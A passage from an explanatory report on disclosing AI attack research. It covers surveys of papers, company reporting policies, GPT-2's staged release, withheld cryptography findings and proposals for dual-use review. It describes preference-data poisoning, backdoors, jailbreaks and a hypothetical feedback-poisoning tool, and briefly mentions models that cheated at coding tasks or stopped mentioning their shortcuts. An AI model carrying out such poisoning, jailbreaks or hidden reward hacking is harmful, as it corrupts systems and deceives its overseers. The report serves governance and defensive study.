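| Happe and Cito | 54 | 37 (68%) | 1 |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154 | 315 (27%) | 257 (22%) |

These percentages don't measure how ethical each field is. Most of the 839 security papers without an ethics discussion offered theory, proofs, better designs or ways to detect vulnerabilities, and did not reveal a specific flaw or study people. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with about 21% of the others.

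Only one of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's sample reported a new vulnerability of the traditional kind, and its authors told the vendor. The other 53 had none to disclose, because their agents mostly used known attacks.

Lent and colleagues' finding that none of the 80 papers they surveyed mentioned disclosure is harder to explain away. If the papers had mentioned it as often as the security researchers did, about 18 would have done so. Some of the difference arises because many of the papers attacked old, freely available models such as Google's BERT, which newer models have long surpassed. But papers that attacked newer commercial models did not mention warning anyone either. Some authors may have warned a company without mentioning it in their paper, which the survey could not detect.

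About 37% of the 80 papers mentioned possible misuse. Papers on backdoors, the subject closest to reward poisoning, did so most often. A few authors, mostly of papers on defences, claimed that their work carried no risk. Others disagreed, and one team pointed out that attackers could study its defence to get round it.

### Recognising a risk and reducing it

Authors who mention a danger do not always act on it. In Happe and Cito's sample, 31 papers (57%) acknowledged that others could misuse the agent, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted disclosing a vulnerability, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers as concrete countermeasures. Including general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the share to a third.

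By contrast, 91% of the papers described some protection for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network. That protects the researchers and their test systems, but someone who obtains the program can run it elsewhere. Similarly, a reward-poisoning experiment on a private copy of a model harms no customers, but a reader could still try the method on a real service.

Authors released the code for 21 of the 54 papers and the prompts that direct the agent for another six. Only four papers state that the authors withheld the code or limited access to it for security reasons. The remaining 23 do not mention whether the code is available.

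Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged the risk of misuse, compared with 44% of those that released neither. Authors who release a tool may feel obliged to discuss its dangers. They may also discuss the dangers as a substitute for withholding the tool. Either way, an ethics statement is a poor guide to whether a tool is available to attackers.

Nine papers described ways to get around a language model's safeguards against harmful requests, and none reported telling the company that provides the model. For three other papers, researchers had contacted companies about dangerous abilities they had observed, so researchers in this field knew whom to contact.

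Happe and Cito expect that the new conference rules may leave much of this gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms. Their prediction is plausible but untested, since most of the surveyed papers came out before the 2026 rules. Repeating the survey in two or three years could test it. If more authors listed risks but the share with concrete countermeasures stayed near 15%, the rules would have increased disclosure more than mitigation.

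Releasing more code can sometimes help defenders. Lent and colleagues criticise authors for releasing too little, since 36% of the papers in their sample had no usable public code. They argue that criminals will find the time to rebuild an attack from its description, whereas defenders are busy and need a working example to test their systems. This argument is strongest when defenders can act on the example quickly, and weaker for an attack on training data if the only remedy is to retrain an expensive model.

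### Whether companies want to hear about it

NeurIPS says authors should follow a system owner's disclosure procedure, which is possible only if the owner has one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched company websites and the main platforms for reporting security flaws.

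Researchers found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies they examined. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports, and 16% had a formal policy without payment. The rest offered little more than a contact address. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8% had no channel.

Even where a reporting channel exists, researchers may not know whether it accepts reports about AI. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded certain kinds of reports.

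| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Copying a model by querying it (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden or hostile instructions in a model's input (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Talking a model out of its safety rules (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |

Data poisoning is the category closest to false preference data, and most of the policies that mention it accept reports of it. But only six of the 264 companies, about 2%, do so. Others might accept a report under their general security rules, particularly if the attack exposed customers' data. A researcher would have to ask, and more than a third of the companies have no obvious person to contact.

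The figures for jailbreaking may also help explain why the nine bypasses were not disclosed. Companies that address jailbreaking usually exclude it, so a researcher might reasonably expect a company not to act on a report. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other companies exclude AI problems that they cannot reproduce or fix, or that have no measurable effect on security.

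These exclusions make sense for a programme that pays for each flaw, because a company could otherwise owe money for thousands of odd answers, but they are a weaker reason to refuse information. Some companies avoid the problem by accepting reports about AI through a separate channel that offers no reward.

Companies have been updating their policies quickly, so the share with clear rules may be higher now. The first mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found was from 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. At least 20 companies made AI-related changes in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025.

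A warning can also fail after it reaches the right company. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and colleagues, who told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. Carlini and colleagues had more success after they found a way to steal part of a commercial language model. According to Lent and colleagues, the team reported the attack to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. That attack targeted a running service, which OpenAI could change, but corrupted training data may already have shaped a finished model, and its owner may then have to choose between paying to retrain it and accepting the risk.

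### Seven papers on reward manipulation

None of the surveys looked at reward manipulation separately. Seven papers from the earlier sections, chosen to cover different kinds of attack, show how well the usual advice to warn the vendor would apply to this research.

| Paper | What the researchers attacked | Who might need a warning | What defenders can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2019) | Four small simulated environments | No particular company | A way to estimate how cheaply someone could attack a dataset |
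| Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) | A simulated chain and a navigation task | No particular company | The attack formula, from which two of the researchers later helped build a defence |
| Rando and Tramèr (2023) | Llama 2 language models | Developers who train on human feedback | Evidence that ordinary accuracy tests miss the attack |
| Fu and colleagues (2024) | 22 language models | Developers who train on human preferences | Tests of two training methods that reduced the damage only slightly |
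| Duan and colleagues (2025) | Image generators | Developers who use certain public image-recognition components | Evidence that common detectors miss most of the corrupted pairs |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) | Three simulated control tasks | No particular company | A test of whether a training environment is vulnerable |
| Sanderson and colleagues (2026) | Llama 3 and Qwen3 language models | Developers who take training data from outside sources | Evidence that developers should test several training stages together |

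Three of the seven papers attacked only simulations, so no company had a flawed product to fix. It would be unfair to fault their authors for not warning anyone.

The other four used real models, but there was little reason to warn only the companies that made them. Meta's released version of Llama 2, for example, did not contain Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, which the researchers added by training their own copies on false comparisons. The weakness is in a training method that many developers use, and any of them could be exposed if they accept preference data from people they cannot trust.

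These papers mostly help defenders by giving them ways to measure the danger. This helps a developer decide how carefully to check raters, but it does not repair a corrupted model. A defence may also come later and in a different paper, as it did after the work of Rakhsha and colleagues, so a reviewer who demanded one immediately might delay the work that makes it possible.

Seven hand-picked papers cannot show what researchers in this area usually do. A proper audit would take a random sample and record whether each paper has an ethics statement, releases its code, offers a defence and says that anyone affected was warned. It would also need a "not applicable" category, like the one Happe and Cito used, so that it doesn't fault theoretical papers for not warning vendors when there were none to warn.

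Authors who find an attack on a widely used training method could adapt a practice from computer security. When no single organisation is responsible for fixing a flaw, researchers sometimes tell a small trusted group or a computer emergency response team, which coordinates the response to security problems. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting those affected 60 to 90 days before publication. A team with a new way to poison preference data could give the largest model developers that much notice if it had not already posted the preprint. Smaller developers would be harder to reach, because anyone can download an open model and train it further, and there is no list of people who do.

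## AI companies that held back results, from GPT-2 to cryptography

An AI company can withhold more than an academic team that has already posted its paper, because the riskiest thing the company has is often a trained model that nobody else possesses. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic restricted a model skilled at hacking in April 2026, and later that year both companies kept quiet about weaknesses they had found in encryption.

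### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release that version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the training data and training code.

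OpenAI made this decision itself and then released larger versions in steps.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released (parameters) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

In the meantime, OpenAI gave a few outside research groups early access to the larger versions. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the results. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, readers gave text from the largest version an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. By that measure, the largest version added little risk. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

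Many researchers objected to the original decision. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. Outsiders could not easily check whether the full model was as dangerous as OpenAI feared, because they did not have access to it.

The withheld model was also cheap to recreate. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own version of the largest GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The public therefore had a comparable model six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and three months before OpenAI released the full version.

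OpenAI had expected other groups to reproduce its work and said it wanted to give people time to discuss the consequences. But there was no flaw to repair in that time. The nearest thing to a remedy was a program that recognised GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy. If 100 of a website's 10,000 posts were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 95 of the machine-written posts and 495 of the human ones. About five in six of the flagged posts would therefore come from people. OpenAI considered the detector too inaccurate to use alone.

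The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that the staged release worked. GPT-2's output may have been too poor to be useful to spammers, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. They could fix the flaws that an attacker with the same model might have used, whereas OpenAI's partners in 2019 could study GPT-2 but do little about its misuse.

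Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws than earlier models, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Attackers need to turn a flaw into a working break-in, whereas defenders can often repair it once they know where it is. Epoch's findings therefore support Anthropic's worry about attackers better than they support the claim that early access greatly helped defenders. A model that can exploit flaws can still help defenders decide which ones to fix first.

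A seven-month lead also limits what a restriction can achieve. If other developers had stayed on the earlier trend, they would have matched the model by about November 2026, whether or not Anthropic restricted it.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use sooner than that, on 9 June, about two months after the restriction began. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so protection then depended partly on how well those safeguards recognised dangerous requests. The value of the two-month delay depends on how many serious flaws the Glasswing organisations fixed and how quickly their customers installed the fixes.

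### Three sets of cryptographic results

Anthropic next held back knowledge, which is easier to copy than a model and impossible to recall once released. In 2026, its researchers used AI to find weaknesses in several methods of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. The company did not handle all the weaknesses the same way.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

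On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum cryptography standards. These standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. Before publishing, the company showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The research describes a theoretical attack that would require a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

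The third set of results is still secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models.

| Result | Effect on systems in use | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and shortened AES | None | Published them |
| Research on lattices | No practical attack | Consulted cryptographers and the government, then published |
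| Weaknesses found in unreleased tests | Some cryptography in use is weaker than people thought | Told the government and withheld the methods |

Anthropic was more cautious when more people relied on the cryptography. It could publish an attack on a scheme that nobody uses without first giving anyone time to prepare. The life-science editors of 2003 had no such simple test, because a pathogen can do harm without anyone adopting it.

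### What the government and the companies disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that these two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told officials in the summer that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The officials were at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and breaks other countries' codes.

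The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other federal offices judged that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that operators were advised to list the cryptography they use, identify equipment they cannot update and move web connections to an approved modern protocol. Matishak and Martin add that larger versions of some older algorithms could serve as a stopgap. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster move.

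Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the resulting speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older methods, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

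The warning may also have revealed part of the secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library. Valsorda compared the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance and inferred which widely used type might be vulnerable. He may be wrong, but any warning detailed enough to act on shows a skilled reader where to look. The shortened bird flu papers had posed a similar problem.

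The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm people. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They gave no date or condition for publishing the methods. With the botulinum toxin papers, the researchers had said what would have to happen before they released the sequence.

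### The reported request to pause

The government reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic both to withhold findings and to stop research, which are separate decisions. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had in recent weeks asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. Any further research was to be done by a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

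Reuters then reported that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see significant findings first and limit how commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

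These accounts rely on unnamed people and do not fully agree. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. The joint statement announced no pause and argued against slowing legitimate research. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI. The agency could say this even if it had made the request, because a pause on one subject would not necessarily slow AI as a whole. The government probably did ask for some kind of restraint, since several outlets independently reported a request. The terms, and how far each company complied, are less certain.

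VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the arrangement has more influence over models than the biosecurity advisory board had over the bird flu papers. But the board's advice was public, and its dissenting members could explain why they disagreed. Outsiders who do not know that a model was withheld cannot judge the decision.

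### Goldwasser's case for careful disclosure

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports restraint in publishing but not in research. Her article of 4 December, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because people need time to assess it and respond. But she argues that slowing research is a mistake. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

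Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and any new restrictions would apply to the AI companies that cite her article. These interests are a reason to check the argument, which depends on how an adversary would learn of a weakness.

Suppose defenders need 18 months after the first warning to replace a vulnerable encryption method, and a hostile government would find the weakness on its own in 24 months. Defenders would finish with six months to spare. A pause that delayed the discovery and the warning by a year would make them less safe, because they would finish in month 30 and the government could read their messages for six months.

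If the hostile government could not find the weakness on its own but could steal knowledge of it from an American company, the pause would help, because there would be nothing to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear this kind of theft by China.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser, because if two teams can make a discovery within months of each other, a third probably can too. The support is limited, since both teams had some of the world's strongest models. Security can also reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research. On balance, her distinction is sound for a weakness that others are likely to find anyway, provided the companies can protect what they learn.

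Soghoian accepts that telling AI companies to stop this research would be unwise, but doubts that the NSA should control what the public learns. The agency may want to use a weakness to gather intelligence, so it has a reason to keep it secret longer than defenders would like. Soghoian would rather brief independent cryptographers, let them speak publicly, and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, speak for the government.

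### What made withholding workable

The three decisions differed in how many people knew the secret, whether anyone could act on a warning, and whether a remedy existed and could be applied in time.

| Condition | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Encryption weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Only until others trained a copy | Yes, for the model itself | At least two companies, plus those they or the government briefed |
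| A recipient able to act | Research groups could study the model but not prevent misuse | Selected organisations could repair their software | Officials could issue guidance, and companies could replace their cryptography |
| A known remedy | Only an imperfect detector | Repairs, one flaw at a time | Post-quantum standards that already existed |
| Time to apply it | Six months before a public copy | About two months before a similar model's release | Not known |

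GPT-2 had the weakest case for secrecy by this measure, because nobody could use the delay to remove the danger. With Mythos Preview, each flaw repaired removed one opportunity for attackers, even if the organisations never found them all.

The encryption weaknesses had the clearest remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the new standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in those standards. People could therefore protect themselves by following public advice, without knowing the secret method. Health officials, by contrast, would have needed the hidden details of the bird flu papers for monitoring, so the government had to consider whom to trust with those details.

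The secret may not last long enough. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, but other organisations will take longer. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the federal government, while Matishak and Martin give 2035, with earlier dates for the most important systems. Either way, the secret may have to last for years, and a third team could discover it at any point.

Even after everyone adopts the new encryption standards, messages intercepted earlier would remain at risk. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a hospital sends a patient's records today and changes its encryption next year, an eavesdropper who copied the records still has them under the old encryption. If the secret method breaks that encryption, publishing it after the hospital's change would still let the eavesdropper read them.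 The companies may therefore have reason to withhold some details long after the new standards are in use everywhere.

### Research on reward manipulation

None of these decisions concerned reward manipulation. Companies have published some of what they know about it. Anthropic has published experiments on models that learned to cheat at programming tasks, and Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely* describes a misapplied penalty after which a model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts. It is unclear whether any company has held back other results, because companies can run training experiments without telling anyone.

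A developer that withheld such a result could still announce that it existed, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December. If it had found an easy way to poison preference data, it could name the stage of training at risk and the developers it had warned, but leave out how to choose the false comparisons. Other developers could then check where their data came from. But they would have no equivalent of the post-quantum standards to switch to, because the defences tested so far stop only some attacks.

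## Proposals to extend dual-use review to AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic decided case by case what to withhold. Since 2021, several groups have proposed more general rules for risky AI research, some borrowed from biology. None of the groups wrote specifically about reward manipulation, so applying their proposals to it takes some interpretation.

Two hypothetical papers show how the proposals differ. The theorem paper presents a provably faster method for finding the smallest reward change that makes a target policy optimal, and tests it on small simulated grids. The tool paper presents a working program that corrupts a named company's preference data. It writes false comparisons, submits them through the feedback buttons in the company's chatbot and gets past the company's filters. Both teams want to publish their code.

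A paper that supplies a working attack tool is a more urgent concern than one that contains only mathematics. A review scheme that doesn't distinguish between them will either delay a lot of harmless mathematics or miss working attacks.

### A separate review before publication

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. It makes two recommendations to each of three groups. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it used, and should discuss those consequences openly. Research leaders should consider harms earlier and praise people who point them out. Conferences and journals should assess how well authors discuss possible harms and set up a separate review for risky papers.

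In that separate review, experts from several fields would examine papers that pose a significant risk but are otherwise good enough to accept. They would first look for a way to publish the work, for example by removing details, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. In rare cases they could decide that the risks justify withholding it. Partnership on AI wants to keep this review apart from ordinary peer review because assessing these risks requires different expertise. It also warns against relying only on authors' own accounts of the risks, since they might play down serious ones to avoid rejection.

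The theorem paper would probably need only a short discussion of harms. Partnership on AI expects less from authors whose work is far from any application, such as a new technique for training models in general. Reviewers would probably flag the tool paper. Partnership on AI notes that researchers must be able to warn people about an attack without making it easy for malicious users to carry out, so the experts might let the authors describe the weakness but withhold the program.

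However, the trigger for review is vague. Partnership on AI concedes that AI researchers do not agree on what counts as risky, and suggests sorting research into risk levels like those for biology laboratories. One sign of higher risk would be that a technique makes some activity "vastly more scalable". The tool fits this description, since one person could use it to submit thousands of false comparisons. But a strict reviewer could decide that the theorem fits too, because it speeds up a calculation that attackers use.

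Finding qualified reviewers would be difficult too. On its project page, Partnership on AI proposes a shared pool of experts who sign confidentiality agreements and advise on hard cases. It also worries that small organisations could not afford the extensive internal reviews that large ones can. To limit bureaucracy, it suggests clearing low-risk work quickly, which would also help small organisations somewhat.

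Conferences have adopted measures similar to some of Partnership on AI's recommendations, but the recommendations did not prompt all of them. NeurIPS had already announced its impact statements and checklist when the recommendations appeared. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022) described such measures as still experimental. NeurIPS's ethics reviewers now do part of the proposed separate review's work, though they can only advise.

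Partnership on AI also encouraged researchers to explore an advisory body like NSABB, the US biosecurity board. It saw two weaknesses in that model: a US board could not cover research worldwide, and nobody learned whether the journals would have followed NSABB's original recommendation on bird flu, because the board reversed it.

### Borrowing biology's categories

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) argue that research on powerful generative AI should count as dual-use research of concern. They rewrite the seven categories used for such research in biology to fit language models.

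| In biology, research that | For language models |
|---|---|
| Makes a biological agent more harmful | Models can write persuasive disinformation or improve cyberattacks |
| Helps an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Models can behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways |
| Changes which species an agent infects | Cheap models let more people misuse them |

Biology's categories describe what a particular experiment would do, while the rewritten ones mostly describe what language models in general can do. They therefore cover almost any research on a powerful model, including work on making a chatbot better at suggesting recipes. US officials created the DURC category to pick out a small part of biology, and the rewritten version would not be that selective.

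The new category covers the tool paper, whose target is a language model, but not the theorem paper, whose agents only move around simulated grids. The proposal classifies research by the system it studies rather than by how dangerous it is, so a theorem about how many false comparisons it takes to corrupt a language model would also count as research of concern, even if nobody could use it in practice.

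Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, attacks by independent human testers, and publication of the results alongside the model. They also want rules that divide responsibility among developers, users and others, so that researchers are not liable for everything a system might later do. They do not propose a reviewing body that could order changes to either paper.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis raise several objections to their own proposal. The guidance for biology asked scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios, which is hard in practice. Governments usually enforce DURC rules through research grants, but private companies pay for most work on large models. Developers can also work in another country or in secret, and heavy rules could shut out less established teams. Grinbaum and Adomaitis reply that restrictions should be as light as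 possible, and that the DURC label would still have political value by showing that governments take the technology's influence seriously. That may be true, but the label would not help an editor decide what to do with the tool paper.

Biology's categories carry over more directly to AI models that work on biology. A model that designs changes to help a virus escape immunity does on a computer part of what a DURC experiment does in a laboratory. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) want developers and governments to test for such abilities before a model's release, starting with the abilities that could help cause a pandemic. Of the abilities they list as examples, researchers had fully demonstrated only the design of viral variants that evade immunity.

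The developer would decide before testing what result is unacceptable and what to do if a model produces it. The options include leaving dangerous data out of training, restricting who can use the model and asking the government to weigh the model's risks and benefits. Pannu and colleagues prefer to test for abilities rather than for knowledge of listed pathogens, because a list can miss new threats. They acknowledge that academics are under pressure to release models openly. They also acknowledge that some companies keep their tests secret for fear of helping attackers, so they propose a secure system through which companies could share tests with one another and with governments.

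This proposal covers neither imagined paper because neither involves a biological model, but its method could still be useful. A reviewer might ask whether a paper lets an outsider change a deployed model's behaviour through the model's public feedback channel, and set a success rate above which the code needs review. Only the tool, not the theorem, would meet that test. Someone would still have to choose the success rate, but this question is much more precise than whether a paper poses a significant risk.

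### Review before the research begins

Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that safeguards should start early in the research process because AI is hard to govern. These safeguards include risk assessments, checklists, advance registration of study plans, and review by research ethics committees.

Early review could help substantially with the tool paper, because its plan would already reveal the danger. A committee could ask the authors to attack a private copy of the model, contact the company and decide who will get the code before they write it. The committee would have little to assess in the theorem paper's plan, since its authors may not yet know whether a faster method exists.

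Reviewers using a crude checklist could still treat the two alike. If the only question were whether someone could use the results to attack an AI system, both teams would have to answer yes. Their answers would differ if the checklist also covered whether the work targets a system in use and what access an attacker would need.

Research ethics committees may not be ready to review AI research for dual-use risks. *Looking before we leap*, a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, found that traditional research governance often fails to address the problems AI raises. Digital Government Hub's summary of the report lists a lack of expertise among the committees' six main challenges. The report recommends better training, more funding and members from more disciplines. Universities have begun to respond, and *Ethics Review of AI research* (2025) describes a workshop that Oxford held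 while revising its ethics review process.

Most university committees also look mainly at risks to research participants, and neither imagined paper has participants. Germany avoids this problem by having separate committees for research that raises security concerns. Brenneis helped Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues write the *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research* for these committees. But university committees have no authority over a company's own researchers, so early review could slow academics down while leaving the largest developers to judge their own work.

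### Telling the people who can fix the problem

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) bases its proposal on software security rather than biology. It defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and limits. The developer would first state that purpose and those limits in a model card, a standard document describing the model. An automated process would help reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

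The panel exists because developers and outsiders can easily disagree about whether a model has a flaw. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so one missed message is hardly worth reporting, but a simple method that gets spam past the filter every time should be reported. A developer might still dismiss a valid report by insisting that the model works within its normal error rate. Cattell and colleagues would also let the scope grow to include common uses that the developer did not foresee, so that developers cannot avoid reports by defining a model's purpose too narrowly.

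This approach separates the two papers. The tool resembles the reliable way past the spam filter, and a specific company can be notified. The theorem paper involves no deployed model to report and nobody in particular to warn. Partnership on AI's project page describes a similar difficulty with realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human vision that no company can repair.

Later proposals deal with attacks that affect several developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that distribute reports by subject, so that Meta, for example, could sign up to receive every report about Llama 3.3. It also calls for legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

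In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system of this kind after comparing 12 existing ones and consulting 49 experts. The existing forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who received reports wanted enough detail to act on them. The new form therefore has six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant. Users can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies.

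The tool paper's authors could use FLARE-AI to warn other companies that collect feedback in the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop the system, so large developers are well placed to receive such warnings. A small firm that trains an open model on its own customers' feedback may never get one. Flaw disclosure also does not settle whether authors should publish the program after warning people.

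### Checking claims that a model is safe

Most of these proposals are about research that could cause harm. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses papers that offer reassurance without enough evidence. Its proposed rule would apply to papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough, stays below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. It would also cover any paper that tests a model for certain dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks on its own.

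Authors would have to list each safety claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure for its evidence.

| Level | When it applies | What the authors must share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds little risk | Everything needed to repeat the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence, with a confidential panel, and a summary with the public | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
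| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

Ordinary reviewers would check these choices in the first year. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would examine confidential evidence for at most five papers per conference cycle. Reviewers could ask for revisions or weaken a claim, and the conference could reject a paper whose authors asked for confidential review in bad faith.

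The rule would apply to neither imagined paper, because neither claims that a model is safe. It would apply to the tool paper if the paper added a defence and concluded that the defence adequately protected the company's model, provided the model was advanced enough. The paper would then face more scrutiny with the defence than with the attack alone.

Controlled disclosure would still suit the tool paper well. A panel could run the program to confirm that it works, while the public read only a summary. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time.

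They expect critics to object that strict rules would drive companies to publish elsewhere. They reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it credibility that a corporate report lacks. This is plausible for a company that wants regulators to believe its safety claims, but less so for the tool paper, which could get plenty of attention as a preprint.

Another objection is that the few qualified reviewers often have ties to the companies they would judge. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude academics who had received money from a leading AI company in the previous two years, and would bar panel members from judging anyone they had co-written a paper with in the previous five. These rules would make the panel more independent but shrink the already small pool of reviewers.

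### Where the proposals draw the line

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who reviews, and what they can do | Theorem paper | Tool paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | A significant risk of harm | A separate expert group, which can seek changes or advise against publication | Probably a short statement | Probably full review |
| Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Research on powerful generative AI | No particular body, though independent testers would examine models | Not covered | Covered |
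| Pannu and colleagues | A biological AI model that may have dangerous abilities | Developers and governments, which can restrict access | Not covered | Not covered |
| Brenneis | The start of an AI project | Research ethics committees, which can usually ask for changes | Little to assess | Risk visible in the plan |
| Cattell and colleagues | Behaviour outside a model's purpose and limits | The developer, with a panel to settle disputes | Not covered | Covered |
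| Vishwarupe and colleagues | A claim that an advanced model is safe | Reviewers and a confidential panel, which can weaken claims | Not covered | Not covered, unless it makes such a claim |

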